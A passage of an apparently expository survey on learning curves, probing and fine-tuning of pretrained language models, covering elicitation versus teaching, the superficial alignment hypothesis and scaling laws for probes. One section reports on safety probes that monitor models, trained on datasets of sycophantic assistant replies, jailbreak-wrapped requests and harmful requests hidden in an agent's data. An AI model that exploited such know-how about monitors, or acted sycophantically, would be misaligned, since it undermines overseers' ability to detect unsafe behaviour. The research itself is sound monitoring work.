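|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 49 | 87 | 42 | 50 |
| BERT-WWM | 46 | 80 | 47 | 53 |
| BERT-large | 48 | 75 | 45 | 51 |
| BERT-base | 47 | 71 | 43 | 48 |
| RoBERTa-base | 40 | 57 | 41 | 46 |
| ESIM baseline | 39 | 49 | 49 | 54 |
| People | – | 92 | – | 85 |

RoBERTa-large came close to human accuracy on property conjunction, but it needed many training examples to do so. If the training sizes were the usual seven, a WS of 49 and a final accuracy of 87% imply a weighted average of only 46% over the six smaller sizes. The new head explains part of this slow start. When Talmor and colleagues ran the age comparison in this question format, all the models needed more examples than with the pretrained head, though RoBERTa-large still needed the fewest.

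The language controls do not show where the ability came from. RoBERTa-large lost only 2 points on average when a nonsense word replaced "and", and 4 when almost all the language was removed. These averages understate the effect because they give most weight to small training sets, where the model was barely above chance. A model with a WS of 49 can lose only about 16 points before it is guessing. Even so, RoBERTa-large kept most of its advantage over guessing without the sentence. Talmor and colleagues conclude that the models have some capability on this task, but that it is hard to tell whether they had it before fine-tuning.

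The test concepts never appeared in the training questions, so the knowledge that street signs are found in streets must have come mostly from pretraining. The examples could still teach the model the rule for choosing an answer, which is to pick the option that goes with both properties. A second version of the task supports this. Talmor and colleagues replaced "and" with "but not", which makes the car the right answer in the example above. The models then reached between 79% and 96%, again with little sensitivity to the language. The rule never changes within each version, so a model can learn it without using the words "and" or "but not". A model trained on a mixture of the two versions would have to use those words to answer correctly.

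On encyclopedic composition, the baseline beat every pretrained model, though it beat BERT-WWM by only a point or two. Talmor and colleagues had first trained the models on all the individual facts the questions required, including those behind the test questions, so missing facts should not have been the cause. The pretrained models apparently couldn't combine the facts and were slow to learn how. Training on the combined questions may instead have partly overwritten the facts.

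### How fine-tuning alters representations

Some of the knowledge a model seems to gain from fine-tuning was already there, but stored elsewhere in the model. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) probed BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT before and after full fine-tuning. One task was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence were swapped. They gave a linear probe either the vector at the first position, which the fine-tuning head also uses, or the average of the vectors at all positions.

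Fine-tuning on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, made swapped words easier to detect. In the upper half of the network, probe accuracy from the first position rose by 4.7 points for BERT and 5.4 for RoBERTa. With averaged vectors, the gains were only 1.5 and 1.7. The fine-tuned models did not significantly outperform the original models with averaged vectors. Most of the information was therefore already in the network, spread over the sentence, and fine-tuning gathered it at the first position. Mosbach and colleagues found direct signs of this in RoBERTa, where the first position in the last three layers drew on a wider range of words after fine-tuning. A probe on the frozen first-position vector would have underestimated what the model encoded.

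Fine-tuning on film reviews, by contrast, made swapped words harder for probes to detect. Mosbach and colleagues note that their probes cannot show whether the information is gone or has only stopped being linearly separable.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) studied the geometry of the vectors instead. Its method divides the vectors into non-overlapping clusters, each with a single label. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If there are more, the arrangement is more tangled. The paper applied this method to five sizes of BERT and five tasks.

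Fine-tuning greatly simplified the arrangement in the smallest model. For parts of speech, the number of clusters fell from 3,936 to 20, but the accuracy of a probe with two hidden layers rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. A probe flexible enough to follow the complicated boundaries could therefore extract almost as much of the information before fine-tuning. On a task that sorts questions into 50 types, the clusters fell from 399 to 51 and accuracy rose from 68.1% to 84.0%, so fine-tuning also made much more of the information available to the probe.

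In the usual 110-million-weight BERT, the labels for four of the five tasks were linearly separable before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the labels further apart while largely preserving their relative positions. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly adapts existing features, but doesn't prove it, since a new feature could also push labels apart without rearranging them. The training and test vectors also became less alike in every case that Zhou and Srikumar could measure, so some of the change was specific to the training examples. In one case, they diverged especially far and the probe's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%.

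How much the representations change depends heavily on the amount of training. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT on training sets of different sizes and again probed for swapped words. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on the top layer scored 83.2%. Afterwards it scored:

| Fine-tuning task | Full training set | 7,000 examples | 2,500 | 1,000 |
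|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching questions (364,000 pairs) | 54.1% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI (393,000 pairs) | 63.7% | 74.4% | 76.8% | 80.1% |
| CoLA (8,500 sentences) | 89.5% | 89.3% | 88.8% | 88.1% |

Fine-tuning on the full set of question pairs left the probe barely able to detect swapped words. The lower layers changed much less. With a few thousand examples, the top layer stayed fairly close to the original, which gives some support for treating the left end of a fine-tuned curve as evidence about the pretrained model.

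Larger training sets contain more varied examples but also lead to more weight updates. Mehrafarin and colleagues separated the two effects by training on the small sets for as many updates as one pass through the full set takes. The differences in the probe's accuracy then almost disappeared, so most of the loss had come from the number of updates. For question matching, the top-layer results with 7,000 and 2,500 examples were within 2 points of the result with all 364,000.

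Researchers often train for a fixed number of passes through the data, so a model with 4,000 examples receives about 65 times as many updates as one with 62. Under full fine-tuning, each extra update can move the representations further from where pretraining left them. Holding the number of updates constant across the learning curve would better isolate the effect of the additional examples.

### Do probes predict fine-tuned performance?

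A probe for the task itself predicts the ranking of models quite well, at least in Zhou and Srikumar's results on question types. They trained the same kind of probe on the vectors before and after fine-tuning, so the last column below is a close substitute for the fine-tuned model's own accuracy:

| BERT version | Probe on original vectors | Probe on fine-tuned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 million weights | 68.1% | 84.0% |
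| 11.3 million | 74.1% | 88.4% |
| 29.1 million | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| 41.7 million | 80.7% | 89.8% |
| 110.1 million | 85.2% | 90.4% |

Only two neighbouring models change places, and the differences between them are tiny. But the gap between the worst and best models shrinks from 17 points to 6. Someone who used the first column to choose a model for fine-tuning would choose well but greatly overestimate how much the choice mattered. These results come from five versions of one model on a single task, with the full training set, so they do not show that a steep learning curve for a frozen model predicts a steep one after fine-tuning.

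A probe for a property other than the task itself is a poor guide to how well a fine-tuned model does the task, even when the property seems relevant. Mehrafarin and colleagues' model reached 90.6% accuracy at matching questions, although a word-order probe had nearly stopped working on it. When they cut the CoLA training set from 8,500 sentences to 1,000, the model's CoLA score fell from 57.6 to 42.7 (on a correlation scale where 100 is perfect), while the word-order probe's score fell by little more than a point.

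### Eliciting and teaching

For models that write text, researchers usually ask whether fine-tuning *elicits* an ability the model already has or *teaches* one it lacked. The distinction matters more in practice than it did with BERT, because if a released model already has a latent dangerous ability, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out.

Donoway and colleagues designed excess description length to help distinguish elicitation from teaching. It estimates how many useful bits a model absorbs from its training labels. The proposed sign of elicitation is that the excess *per example* falls steadily as the training set grows, whereas in teaching it rises before it falls. The two invented models from the floating-objects example, the fast Model A and the slow Model B, illustrate the difference if we treat their curves as coming from fine-tuning.

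| Training examples | 60 | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, excess bits per example | 0.564 | 0.135 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| Model B, excess bits per example | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.227 | 0.362 |

Model A absorbs about 34 bits from the first 60 labels and nothing afterwards, so its average keeps falling. Model B's average rises because the later examples teach it things that the earlier ones did not. Donoway and colleagues explain such a rise using a task with many separate parts, all of which the model must see before it can generalise. If there are 50 parts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all.

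Learning the answer format can distort these patterns. A model may learn to begin with "The answer is" long before it can work out the answer, and the average then falls before it rises. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

They also explain why a single example can be enough for elicitation. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "A simple addition problem", and one worked example shows the model which kind of response is wanted. They then argue that even one yes-or-no label can supply many bits about which rule applies, but this is true only if the label is surprising. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one predicts "yes", a "yes" identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits, but the learner should expect a "yes" only once in 1,024 times. On average, a yes-or-no label cannot supply more than one bit. Generative models often train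 on answers that are a sentence or longer, which can supply far more.

The best evidence that prior knowledge produces the elicitation pattern is an intervention by Donoway and colleagues. They report that teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with the usual symbol, turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. They also found that randomly permuting the labels brought the excess close to zero. The experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion weights, along with a 1-billion-weight model called TinyStories. *Bits That Count* (2026) extends the approach to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that a few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit a large part of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a model to a comparable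 level took orders of magnitude more bits.

This shows that prior knowledge lets a model learn quickly while absorbing little information. Inferring prior knowledge from a learning curve is less certain, because a task with an easy shortcut, like the numerical reasoning challenge set, could produce the same pattern. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture how a model makes its predictions, so interpreting a small excess as prior knowledge still requires a control that rules out shortcuts.

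Restricting the number of weights that training may change also limits what it can teach. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. A hundred 32-bit weights can store at most 3,200 bits, however many examples are used in training. This limit is firmer than the one set by a small training set because it applies directly to what the model can store from training. The pretrained network must have supplied the rest of the computation, though a few changes could still combine its parts in a new way.

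### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis extends the idea of elicitation to nearly everything a language model can do. Under this hypothesis, models acquire almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches them which style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues (not the Zhou who studied BERT's geometry) proposed it in 2023, after finding that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model good at following instructions.

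Critics replied that on many tasks performance keeps improving well beyond a few examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using undefined terms, and offer a definition. The *complexity* of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance:

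C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can use a model with weights θ without the weights counting toward its length. The hypothesis is then that for many tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small. The difference is the information the model contains about the task.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds:

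- **Data programs** contain compressed training examples and code that fine-tunes the model on them.
- **Weight programs** contain a trained add-on to the model, usually made with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals fixed.
- **Prompt programs** contain compressed instructions or worked examples, which the model reads before each question.

The model compresses the text, so text it predicts well takes up little space. The length of a data program is close to an online codelength, except that it includes the bits needed to encode the questions as well as the answers. Few examples, few weights and short prompts can then all be compared in bits.

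The programs could be very short. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, which leave every weight unchanged. When a prompt is enough, fine-tuning cannot have built the ability, and the main remaining worry is how much information about the task the prompt supplies.

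The argument from few examples needs a comparison with random weights as a control. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got at most 1.1% on GSM8K from an untrained Olmo3-7B, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained one. The adaptation data could not teach school maths to a network that started from random weights.

How superficial adaptation looks still depends on the target. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best GSM8K score. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, reached its best only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. That figure is an upper limit, so a shorter program may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a length that counts as superficial because they see no principled way to choose one. After the developers' own post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant,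 programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Post-training made the performance much easier to reach, but it also included GSM8K's training data, so some of the improvement may come from practice on the task.

The number of weights that change is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because full fine-tuning may alter every weight and still add no more information than its examples contain. Other researchers compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per weight and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, that is 3 billion bits. The largest training set in the study takes up only 30 million bits, and a program can reproduce the fine-tuning from that data.

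The contrast between frozen and fine-tuned models also underlies a dispute over what counts as "superficial" knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts knowledge as superficial only if retraining the model's final linear layer can recover it. By this test, superficial knowledge was enough to make a model's answers safe and non-toxic, but it left a gap on maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to count only linearly encoded knowledge. They also found that retraining the final layer of Olmo3-7B on maths required long programs and gave low accuracy, while other methods were more accurate with much shorter programs. Both results can be right, because a linear head on the model's final vectors can't access what the model needs for school maths, but a short prompt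 or a little fine-tuning can bring out much of it.

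## How do model size and pretraining data change the curve?

So far the horizontal axis has shown the number of labeled task examples given to a learner on top of a fixed pretrained model. Some studies also use the term "learning curve" for a plot against the amount of pretraining text. Each point on that kind of curve is a different pretrained model, and the number of labeled examples stays the same.

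Suppose the two invented models from the floating-objects example are an early and a late version of one model, with Model B the early one. With 60 labelled examples, the early version reaches 53% accuracy and the late version 91%. With 4,000 examples, both reach 91%, so the curve of accuracy against amount of pretraining text is flat. Such a flat curve doesn't show that pretraining has stopped helping, because there may be enough labels to make up for what the early version lacked.

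### From a million words to thirty billion

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, compared RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text. (This is not the Zhang who worked on boundary mass.) They tested three models at each of four training sizes (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words), along with RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words, and three networks with random weights. The results are out of date for current models, but the contrast between abilities is still instructive.

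| Method | What it tests | Where most of the improvement came |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on frozen vectors | Ten tasks, mostly on grammar and meaning | 90% of it below 20 million words |
| Online codelength of such probes | The same ten tasks | Below 100 million words |
| Comparing the probabilities of two sentences | Grammar | Between 1 million and 100 million words |
| Full fine-tuning | Five language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark | Beyond 1 billion words |

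Performance on syntactic tasks levelled off first, with about 10 million words of pretraining data giving 90% of the improvement. Performance on tasks about meaning was still rising slightly after 100 million words. The exception among the probing tasks was Winograd coreference, a test of common sense in which the model judges whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Performance on it rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

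The sentence comparisons give the best evidence that models learn grammar early, because they involve no task training, so labels cannot have made up for missing pretraining. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. Models with 100 million words were within 9 points of human accuracy, and more text added only 6 points. Almost all the improvement in agreement between subject and verb, or between a word like "these" and its noun, came between 1 million and 10 million words. Questions and relative clauses, where a word like "who" may be far from the gap it fills, took up to 100 million. No model became good at quantifiers, where, for example, "nobody ate more than two cookies" is fine but "nobody ate at least two cookies" is odd.

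Zhang and colleagues expected codelength to improve later than accuracy, since it should also reflect how accessible a feature is, but the two curves looked much the same. The loss that remained after training on all the labels dominated the total codelength because it varied far more between models than the rest did. The rest is hard to interpret alone because it was generally lowest for the random networks, from which the probe could learn almost nothing. On many tasks it began to fall once the pretraining text was large enough, which may mean that more text made features more accessible, but this did not happen on all tasks.

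On most of the SuperGLUE tasks, the models were still improving at 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks need common sense, or because a model can encode a grammatical feature well before it uses it. The amount of pretraining also affects which features a model prefers. However, the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words changes the kind of text as well as the amount, since RoBERTa-base also trained on news and web pages that the smaller collections left out. Zhang and colleagues also cite a conflicting result for T5, another pretrained model, which did about as well on such tasks with 500 million words as with 34 billion when both versions trained for the same number of steps. Repeated passes over less text may therefore partly substitute for new text.

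### Two laws for probes

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) varied model size and the number of task examples together. They trained probes on 20 frozen models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and trained each probe on ten amounts of data, from 32 labels to a million. Developers use such probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour. Wu and Wei wanted to predict how well a probe would do before anyone collected labels for it.

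Existing datasets were too easy or had too few labels, so they built six of their own. Each consists of minimal pairs, which are two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one pair in the truth dataset contains "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same statement with the Marine Corps in place of the Army. The other datasets ask whether an assistant is agreeing with a user's false claim, whether a text breaks a given policy, and whether a request is meant to do harm. In two of them, the request is inside a jailbreak (text meant to make a model comply) or inside data that an AI agent reads.

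The measure of success is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Wu and Wei use the error E = 1 − AUROC, the share of these pairs that the probe puts in the wrong order.

Their first law describes the error that remains when labels are plentiful. For a model with N billion weights, this *floor* is

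E(N) = A / N^α

For truth judgement on the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. With a million labels, the measured error was 0.18 for the smallest model and 0.056 for the largest. These figures come from a probe that reads every layer at every token.

The second law describes how the error falls from 0.5 towards the floor as the number of labels D grows:

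E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × D₀ / (D + D₀), where D₀ = B / √N

When D equals D₀, the last fraction is one half, so D₀ is the number of labels needed to move the probe halfway from chance to its floor. The constant B is the same for all model sizes in a family.

The floor measures how well a probe can read a property at all, and the half-way count measures how soon. On Qwen2.5, B is 112 for harmful requests and 111 for harmful requests hidden in an agent's data, so the law has probes approach their floors equally fast on both. But for the 72-billion-weight model the fitted floors are about 0.009 and 0.041. (The label law fits these two tasks less closely than it fits truth.)

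Sample complexity mixes the two quantities. For a target error T, rearranging the second law gives

labels needed = D₀ × (0.5 − T) / (T − E(N))

For truth judgement and a target of 0.20, the largest Qwen2.5 model needed about 480 labels and the smallest about 310,000, a ratio of roughly 650. The ratio of their separately fitted half-way counts is only 34. Much of the remaining gap arises because the smallest model's floor is 0.18, so its probe must make nearly all the improvement it can to reach the target. The larger model therefore needs fewer labels both because it learns faster and because its floor is lower.

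### How well does the shared constant fit?

Wu and Wei first fitted a separate half-way count to each Qwen2.5 model. They then replaced all seven with the single constant B = 3,400. The last column below applies the shared law to the nominal model sizes:

| Weights | Half-way count, fitted separately | Half-way count, shared law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8,177 | 4,800 |
| 1.5 billion | 2,036 | 2,800 |
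| 3 billion | 975 | 2,000 |
| 7 billion | 2,132 | 1,300 |
| 14 billion | 846 | 900 |
| 32 billion | 1,356 | 600 |
| 72 billion | 243 | 400 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the estimated number of labels needed falls from about 8,200 to 240 with separate fits, but only from 4,800 to 400 with the shared law. The estimates from the separate fits also don't fall steadily. They are more than twice as high for the 7-billion-parameter model as for the 3-billion one, and higher for the 32-billion model than for the 14-billion one.

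The formula's root-mean-square difference from the 70 measured errors is 0.017 when each model has its own half-way count and 0.030 with the shared constant, where the largest difference is 0.115. For the 32-billion-parameter model with 1,000 labels, the formula predicts an error of 0.23 with the shared constant and 0.32 with the model's own half-way count, a difference large enough to matter when deciding how many labels to collect.

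The square-root exponent is also uncertain. The seven counts give an estimate of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.15. When Wu and Wei let the exponent vary, it was below 0.5 in eight of the ten combinations of task and model family, and as low as 0.11. Removing model size from the label term raised the average error on truth judgement across the five families from 0.023 to 0.033, so size helps a little to explain how soon a probe learns.

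The evidence on the floor is much stronger. The error with the most labels fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and model family. This error is also easier to predict from model size than how quickly a probe will reach it. Laws fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases with the most labels, compared with 47% over the whole learning curve.

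### Does a larger model encode more?

A larger model probably doesn't encode more than a smaller one if encoding only means that the information is present, since even an untrained network can meet that standard. The more interesting question is whether the larger model has knowledge the smaller one lacks or the same knowledge in a form that is easier to extract.

Extra knowledge must be a large part of why larger models do better at truth judgement. The statements come from a database of facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and a model with half a billion weights cannot know them all. The training labels help little because the test statements concern different relations, so even a million labels about birthplaces and employers would not teach a probe who married whom.

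Larger models also seem to encode useful information in a form that is easier to read. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads every layer at every token with a linear probe that reads one layer at the last token. With a million labels, the fuller probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest. The smallest model evidently had useful information that was missing from the last token's vector at any single layer, or at least not readable there, while in the two largest that one vector was almost enough to match the fuller probe. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the single-vector probe changed AUROC by −0.001 on average across 13 models, so the vector probably did not contain the missing information in a form that a slightly more flexible classifier could read.

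The sycophancy dataset comes closest to holding knowledge constant. It includes only facts that a version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model judged correctly, answering "yes" to the true statement and "no" to the false one. If the larger models' only advantage were knowing more facts, the floor should hardly depend on size here. But the floor fell faster than on the truth dataset, from about 0.15 for the smallest model to 0.02 for the largest, according to the fitted law. This favours simpler presentation, but the filter is weak. Only about an eighth of the fact pairs passed it, while random answers would have passed a quarter. Many of the remaining facts may have passed by luck, and the larger models may know them when the smallest does not. The larger models may also be better at following the conversation, which sometimes has the user deny a claim instead of asserting it.

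A smaller experiment found a similar trend. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on the frozen vectors of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using only emails that the model classified correctly when asked directly. Detectors trained on the larger models often needed fewer examples of spam, though there were exceptions. This support is also only modest, because the filter let through answers that were barely better than chance and spam is an easy concept for these models.

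These comparisons rely on the probe not learning the task by itself, and Wu and Wei state that they ran no control tasks. Nor do they report a baseline from networks with random weights. Several other features of the study do part of the same job:

- **Minimal pairs** remove most cues from topic, length and vocabulary. On 14 public datasets, by contrast, a classifier that only counted words and ignored their order reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. The truth dataset is not perfectly clean, since spelling gives away some of the answers for two of its test relations, one of them people's given names.
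- **The first layer** gave errors of 0.40 to 0.48 on truth judgement even after 100,000 labels. A linear probe therefore could not learn the task from vectors that the network had barely processed.
- **Probe size** does not explain the faster learning. The number of weights in the fuller probe grew from about 21,500 to 655,000 between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. More weights to fit would normally call for more labels, not fewer.

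Wu and Wei also probed unfinished versions of OLMo-3, which comes close to providing the missing baseline and shows how error changes with the amount of pretraining. With a million labels, the 7-billion-parameter model's error on truth judgement was 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining, 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.111 in the released model. The model design, vector width and probe stayed the same, so the improvement came from pretraining. It is harder to separate the effects of size and training text when comparing model families.

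### Pricing pretraining in task examples

If pretraining reduces the number of task examples a model needs, one can ask how many examples it is worth. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and trained other models of the same sizes on Python from random weights. They define the *effective data transferred*, D_T, as the extra Python that the model without pretraining would need in order to match the pretrained one. With small fine-tuning sets, it followed

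D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of weights, not counting those for the vocabulary and word positions. (This α is unrelated to the one in the probe law.) The fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T measured from the curves is about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data, or 300 million characters. The formula gives 142 million, which is the right order of magnitude. With ten times as much Python, the formula's D_T grows by a factor of only 1.5, so the factor by which pretraining multiplies the data falls from about 475 to about 72. Pretraining therefore multiplies the data most at the left end of the learning curve, where fine-tuning data is scarce. Making the model ten times as large multiplies D_T by 2.4.

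Some of this transfer could have come from Python that was already in the English text. Before fine-tuning, the larger models performed as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of that text. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the pretraining data. If the text had already contained the same amount, the effective data should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5, and they conclude that most of the benefit came from the English.

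This comparison with random weights measures how much pretraining helps, but it can't show whether the model already had the relevant skills. As with any fully fine-tuned curve, the 300 million characters could reflect existing skills or just a good starting point for learning Python.

Pretraining can even hurt performance. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest models did worse with pretraining than without it, as if pretraining had made their weights harder to change. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and say that better tuning might have fixed it. Larger models also don't always benefit more from pretraining. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the same kind of formula to models trained on heart recordings. Pretraining reduced the data needed on all six tasks, but the exponent on model size was negative, so the reduction was relatively larger for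 smaller models.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, put both horizontal axes into one formula. It gives the loss after p steps of pretraining and fine-tuning on f examples:

L(p, f) = (A / p^α + G) / f^β + E

G is the *transfer gap*, the part of the need for task data that would remain after any amount of pretraining on the same text. Barnett fitted the formula to 15 stages in the pretraining of Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights. G was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies from an invented world. By the end of pretraining, the term A / p^α had shrunk to about 0.04 for the papers and 0.05 for the biographies. Further pretraining could therefore have reduced the bracket by at most about a fifth for the papers and 2% for the biographies, whose facts the model could not have learned in advance. A gap can also be small when pretraining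 did not cover the subject. The genome of a house cat had a gap of only 0.55, which Barnett attributes to its having little structure to learn.

In Barnett's formula, pretraining does not affect E, the loss that remains with unlimited task data. In Wu and Wei's law, a smaller model has a higher floor no matter how many labels the probe is trained on. The results differ partly because Barnett varied pretraining but not model size, and built a common end point into the formula. The difference is also consistent with the fact that full fine-tuning can add knowledge missing from pretraining, while a probe cannot.

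## When does a learning curve mislead?

A learning curve depends on the pretrained representation, but also on the learner, the dataset and the task format, all of which researchers choose. Their choices can change the curve substantially. Inferring prior knowledge from a curve can therefore mislead, because a model may learn quickly without such knowledge or slowly despite having it.

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how much the format matters. They fully fine-tuned the same RoBERTa-large in two ways. One used a new head with random weights. The other turned each item into a text with a blank, such as a passage and a question followed by a space for "yes" or "no", so that the pretrained head could answer. They then calculated how many more examples the new head needed to reach the same accuracy a, averaged over the range of accuracies that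 both curves covered:

advantage = 1 / (a_high − a_low) × ∫ [n_head(a) − n_blank(a)] da

Filling in a blank took about 3,500 fewer training examples than using a new head on MultiNLI, and about 750 fewer on a set of yes-or-no questions. On a task about word senses, the new head needed about 420 fewer. Both formats started from the same pretrained weights, so a researcher who tried only the new head on MultiNLI could wrongly conclude that the model lacked knowledge, when the format was the reason it needed more examples.

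Researchers can reduce this risk by trying several formats and treating the fastest curve as an upper limit on the number of examples needed. But an untried format may be faster, and the wording of a prompt can itself give the model information about the task.

### Fast learning without prior knowledge

A probe can do well simply by memorising words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for this problem in 17 datasets. In *edge probing*, a probe receives the frozen vectors of a word, a phrase or a pair of them, and predicts a label such as a part of speech. Many test items also appeared in the training data with only one label, so a probe could answer them from memory. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. These are results for a probe with one hidden layer,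 with the accuracies on all items worked out from the drops they report:

| Task | Items answerable from memory | BERT, all items | BERT, other items | Random BERT, all items | Random BERT, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97% | 97% | 84% | 83% | 49% |
| Type of name | 71% | 89% | 85% | 60% | 39% |
| Type of grammatical link | 62% | 93% | 87% | 65% | 44% |
| Whether two words are linked | 68% | 90% | 87% | 82% | 80% |
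| Relation between two nouns | 3% | 66% | 65% | 26% | 26% |

Filtering increased BERT's lead over the random network on parts of speech from 14 points to 35, so memorised words had accounted for much of the random network's score. Filtering made little difference on the fourth task, where the random network still reached 80%. With a linear probe, BERT led by only about one point on that task after filtering, so some other cue must be helping the random network.

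Filtering also changes what the test measures. It leaves only about 1,600 of the 56,684 part-of-speech items. These are mostly words that the probe had not seen or had seen with a different label, so BERT's 84% is its accuracy on unusually hard cases.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra suggest that with large, filtered datasets, researchers may not need codelength to tell trained and random networks apart. They point out that describing a simple probe with p weights takes about (p/2) log n bits for n examples, whichever representation it is trained on. But the total codelength also includes the bits needed for the labels, which depend on how well the probe predicts them, so codelength can still distinguish two representations.

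As with the control tasks, memorising usually takes many examples, so a learning curve can reveal it without any filtering. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, the type of recurrent network used in ELMo. With all the probe's training data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind the best language model on parts of speech, but 8 points behind on a finer task with 1,327 grammatical categories. With 1% of the data, it scored below every trained network and even below a table that gave each word its most frequent label.

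Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a vector. The probes did better with vectors from the untrained network than with vectors from any trained one. The untrained network's vectors preserved the neighbours' identities well, and a probe needs those identities to memorise combinations.

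Memorisation can be fast, however. On the finer task, the table of most frequent labels was right 62% of the time with 1% of the data and 72% with all of it. A few common words make up much of any text, so even the low-data end of a curve needs to be compared with a lookup table built from the same examples.

### Pretraining on character codes

A good probe score may also reveal little about how a model acquired its information. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) pretrained versions of BERT on the same text with different tasks. One was the usual task of predicting hidden words. Another was to predict the remainder when the sum of a hidden word's character codes is divided by 5. For "cat", the codes 99, 97 and 116 add up to 312, so the answer is 2. A third was to predict a random label from 0 to 4 assigned to each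 hidden word.

They then trained probes with a hidden layer on 100,000 sentences per task. These are four of the nine tasks, with figures for an untrained BERT from an earlier study:

| Pretraining exercise | Main phrases of the sentence | Swapped words | Tense | Replaced noun or verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 76.9% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 61.7% |
| Character codes | 81.4% | 82.7% | 88.7% | 54.0% |
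| Random labels | 71.4% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 50.4% |
| None | 55.2% | 50.1% | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The model pretrained on character codes did about as well as the normally pretrained one on most tasks. Alajrami and Aletras call its pretraining objective non-linguistic and suggest that models mainly learn which words occur together, whatever the objective.

But the exercise is still related to language, because each word always has the same remainder. A model that can predict "cat" in the blank can also predict a 2, so learning which words fit the context helps with character codes as it does with ordinary pretraining. The results show that a high probe score is poor evidence for any particular source of the model's knowledge, but not that probes score well when the model has learned nothing about language.

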